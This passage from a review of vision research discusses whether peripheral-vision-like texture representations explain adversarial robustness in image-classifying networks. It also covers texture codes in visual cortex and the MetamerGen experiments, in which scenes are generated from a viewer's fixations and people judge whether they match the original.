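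The advantage may be fairly specific to texforms. In Shah and colleagues' tests, adversarial training hardly improved accuracy on common corruptions, so it doesn't seem to help equally with every kind of damage. Those tests used different networks and images, however, so running Harrington and Deza's two networks on matched blur would be a better check.

Recognising texforms shows that a network is robust in one way, but not that it behaves like a person. People usually fail to recognise texforms, so a network that labels most of them correctly may be less like a human observer in this respect. Settling this would require people's accuracy on the same texforms with the same nine labels, because choosing among nine labels would be easier than naming the object freely.

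### The proposal about robustness

People acquire robust vision without adversarial training. Harrington and Deza propose that eye movements have a similar effect. A person looking around a room sees a cat sharply at one moment and distorted at the next, and learns that both views show the same cat. Learning to give one label to the whole range of images an object produces could create a category boundary that a small change to an image is less likely to cross.

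They support the idea with earlier work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that a network could become robust through standard training if its training images came from an adversarially trained network. If peripheral vision distorts images in much the same way, everyday vision might provide similar training images.

This remains a conjecture, because Harrington and Deza trained no networks. The link to peripheral vision also depends on the similarity between robust images and texforms. Ilyas and colleagues generated their training images from a network that was already robust, so the images may have carried over whatever made it robust. Texforms come from hand-picked statistics and contain nothing learned from attacks. Training a network on texforms in the standard way and then attacking it would therefore test the proposal much better.

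Harrington and Deza say that nobody had done this because of the computing time, and that they were working on it. Deza and colleagues' accelerated method takes 15 minutes per texform, so 100 machines would need about ten days to produce 100,000 images. The nearest evidence comes from Gant and colleagues, whose texture module significantly improved robustness to attacks for scenes but not for objects. This gives little support to the proposal, which is about learning to recognise objects.

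Feather and colleagues provide some indirect evidence against a simple link between human-like representations and robustness. Across 26 visual networks, those that resisted adversarial attacks better also had metamers that people recognised more easily (correlation 0.73). But this mostly reflected the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. A moderate relationship is still possible, but robustness isn't the main thing that determines whether people can recognise a network's metamers.

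A comparison of two modified AlexNets supports the same conclusion. One blurs its feature maps before shrinking them, so that fine patterns don't turn into false coarse ones, and the other has a front end that imitates visual area V1. The two were about equally robust to adversarial attacks, but people recognised the first network's metamers much more easily. Robustness to unfamiliar kinds of image, such as silhouettes and line drawings, was also unrelated to how recognisable the metamers were.

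These experiments measured recognition in central vision, so they don't test Harrington and Deza's proposal directly. Because Harrington and Deza had only one network of each kind, we can't tell whether robustness or some other effect of adversarial training accounts for the difference. Repeating their peripheral tasks with a range of adversarially trained networks would help distinguish these explanations. If a periphery-like representation makes a network robust, images synthesised from the more robust networks should become indistinguishable from the originals closer to fixation.

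### Texture-like codes in the cortex

Texture-like representation may extend beyond the periphery, although the proposal treats it as a peripheral property. In *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, Akshay Jagadeesh and Justin Gardner (2022) synthesised images that kept an object's complex features but scrambled their arrangement. People easily picked out the real object among the scrambled versions. Jagadeesh and Gardner could not identify it from brain scans of cortical regions that respond most to particular categories of object, or from the responses of networks trained to label photographs.

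On this evidence, parts of the visual system that help people recognise objects may themselves represent features with little information about their arrangement. If so, some other process must use the arrangement, since people see differences in arrangement at once. A network with texture-like features could therefore resemble these cortical regions without sharing anything specific to peripheral vision. However, brain scans average over many neurons, so they could miss information about arrangement that individual cells carry.

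*Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) used neurons' responses to steer two image generators, one that tended to produce textures and one that tended to produce whole objects. The balance shifted gradually towards the object generator at later stages of the visual hierarchy. This suggests that later areas are more sensitive to how an object is put together than a pure texture code would be. However, the two generators also differ in architecture and training, and the results don't show which difference matters most, as the paper acknowledges.

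### Scenes generated from a few fixations

*Generating Metamers of Human Scene Understanding* (Raina, Leite and colleagues, 2026) uses the word metamer much more loosely. Its system, MetamerGen, generates a complete scene from the parts of an image a viewer looked at and a degraded copy of the rest. It adapts Stable Diffusion, a program that turns random noise into a realistic picture, guided by another input, usually a caption.

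MetamerGen replaces the caption with two descriptions of the photograph. Both come from DINOv2, a network that learned to describe images without labels and divides each picture into a 32 by 32 grid of patches. The first description keeps only the patches that the viewer fixated, each about 1.2° wide. The second covers the whole picture after the program shrinks it to a quarter of its width and height and enlarges it again. Stable Diffusion then fills in plausible detail wherever the viewer did not look.

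In the main experiment, 45 participants looked freely around a photograph until they had made one, two, three, five or ten fixations. The screen then went blank for five seconds while MetamerGen generated a new scene from those fixations. Participants then saw either the original or the new scene for 200 milliseconds and said whether it was the same as the first picture. They judged 29.4% of the generated scenes to be the same. Another 12 people saw scenes generated from random locations instead of their own fixations, and their rate of 27.7% was not significantly different.

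A second experiment, with ten new participants, removed one description at a time:

| Information used to generate the scene | Judged the same |
|---|---|
| Fixated detail and degraded periphery | 54.5% |
| Degraded periphery only | 45.8% |
| Fixated detail only | 8.4% |

The degraded copy accounts for most of the system's success, and the fixated patches add about nine points. But the complete system's rate had risen from 29.4% to 54.5%, although the system had not changed. Raina and colleagues suggest that scenes made from fixated detail alone were so obviously wrong that participants became more willing to accept the others.

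When people are asked whether two pictures are the same, their answers depend on how strict they decide to be as well as on what they can see. An oddity task avoids this weakness because participants have to pick out the different picture however strict they are. An acceptance rate of 54.5% would be impressive if participants accepted the true original only 60% of the time, but not if they accepted it 95% of the time.

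Raina and colleagues also tried to predict the judgments from measurements of the images. The best single predictor was DreamSim, a similarity score trained on human judgments, while pixel similarity had no effect. But their final set of measurements explained only about 4% of the variation, so it remains mostly unknown why people accepted some generated scenes and rejected others.

Raina and colleagues define scene metamers as two scenes with "an equivalent understanding", and in practice count a generated scene as one if a participant judges it to be the same as the original. In tests of pooling models, two images count as metamers only if observers who keep their eyes still can't tell them apart better than chance over many trials. MetamerGen's participants moved their eyes, waited five seconds and answered once. Someone who said "same" may have been unable to see that a chair had changed,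 or may have seen the chair clearly and forgotten it. The experiment tells us about what people retain from a scene, but it can't separate peripheral loss from forgetting.

The simulated periphery is also only a uniformly blurred copy, so it doesn't get worse with distance from fixation or reproduce crowding. Replacing it with pseudo-foveated images from COCO-Periph would show whether pooled texture statistics lead to scenes that people accept more often. Participants would need to compare both versions in the same session, because acceptance rates shift so much with the other images they see.
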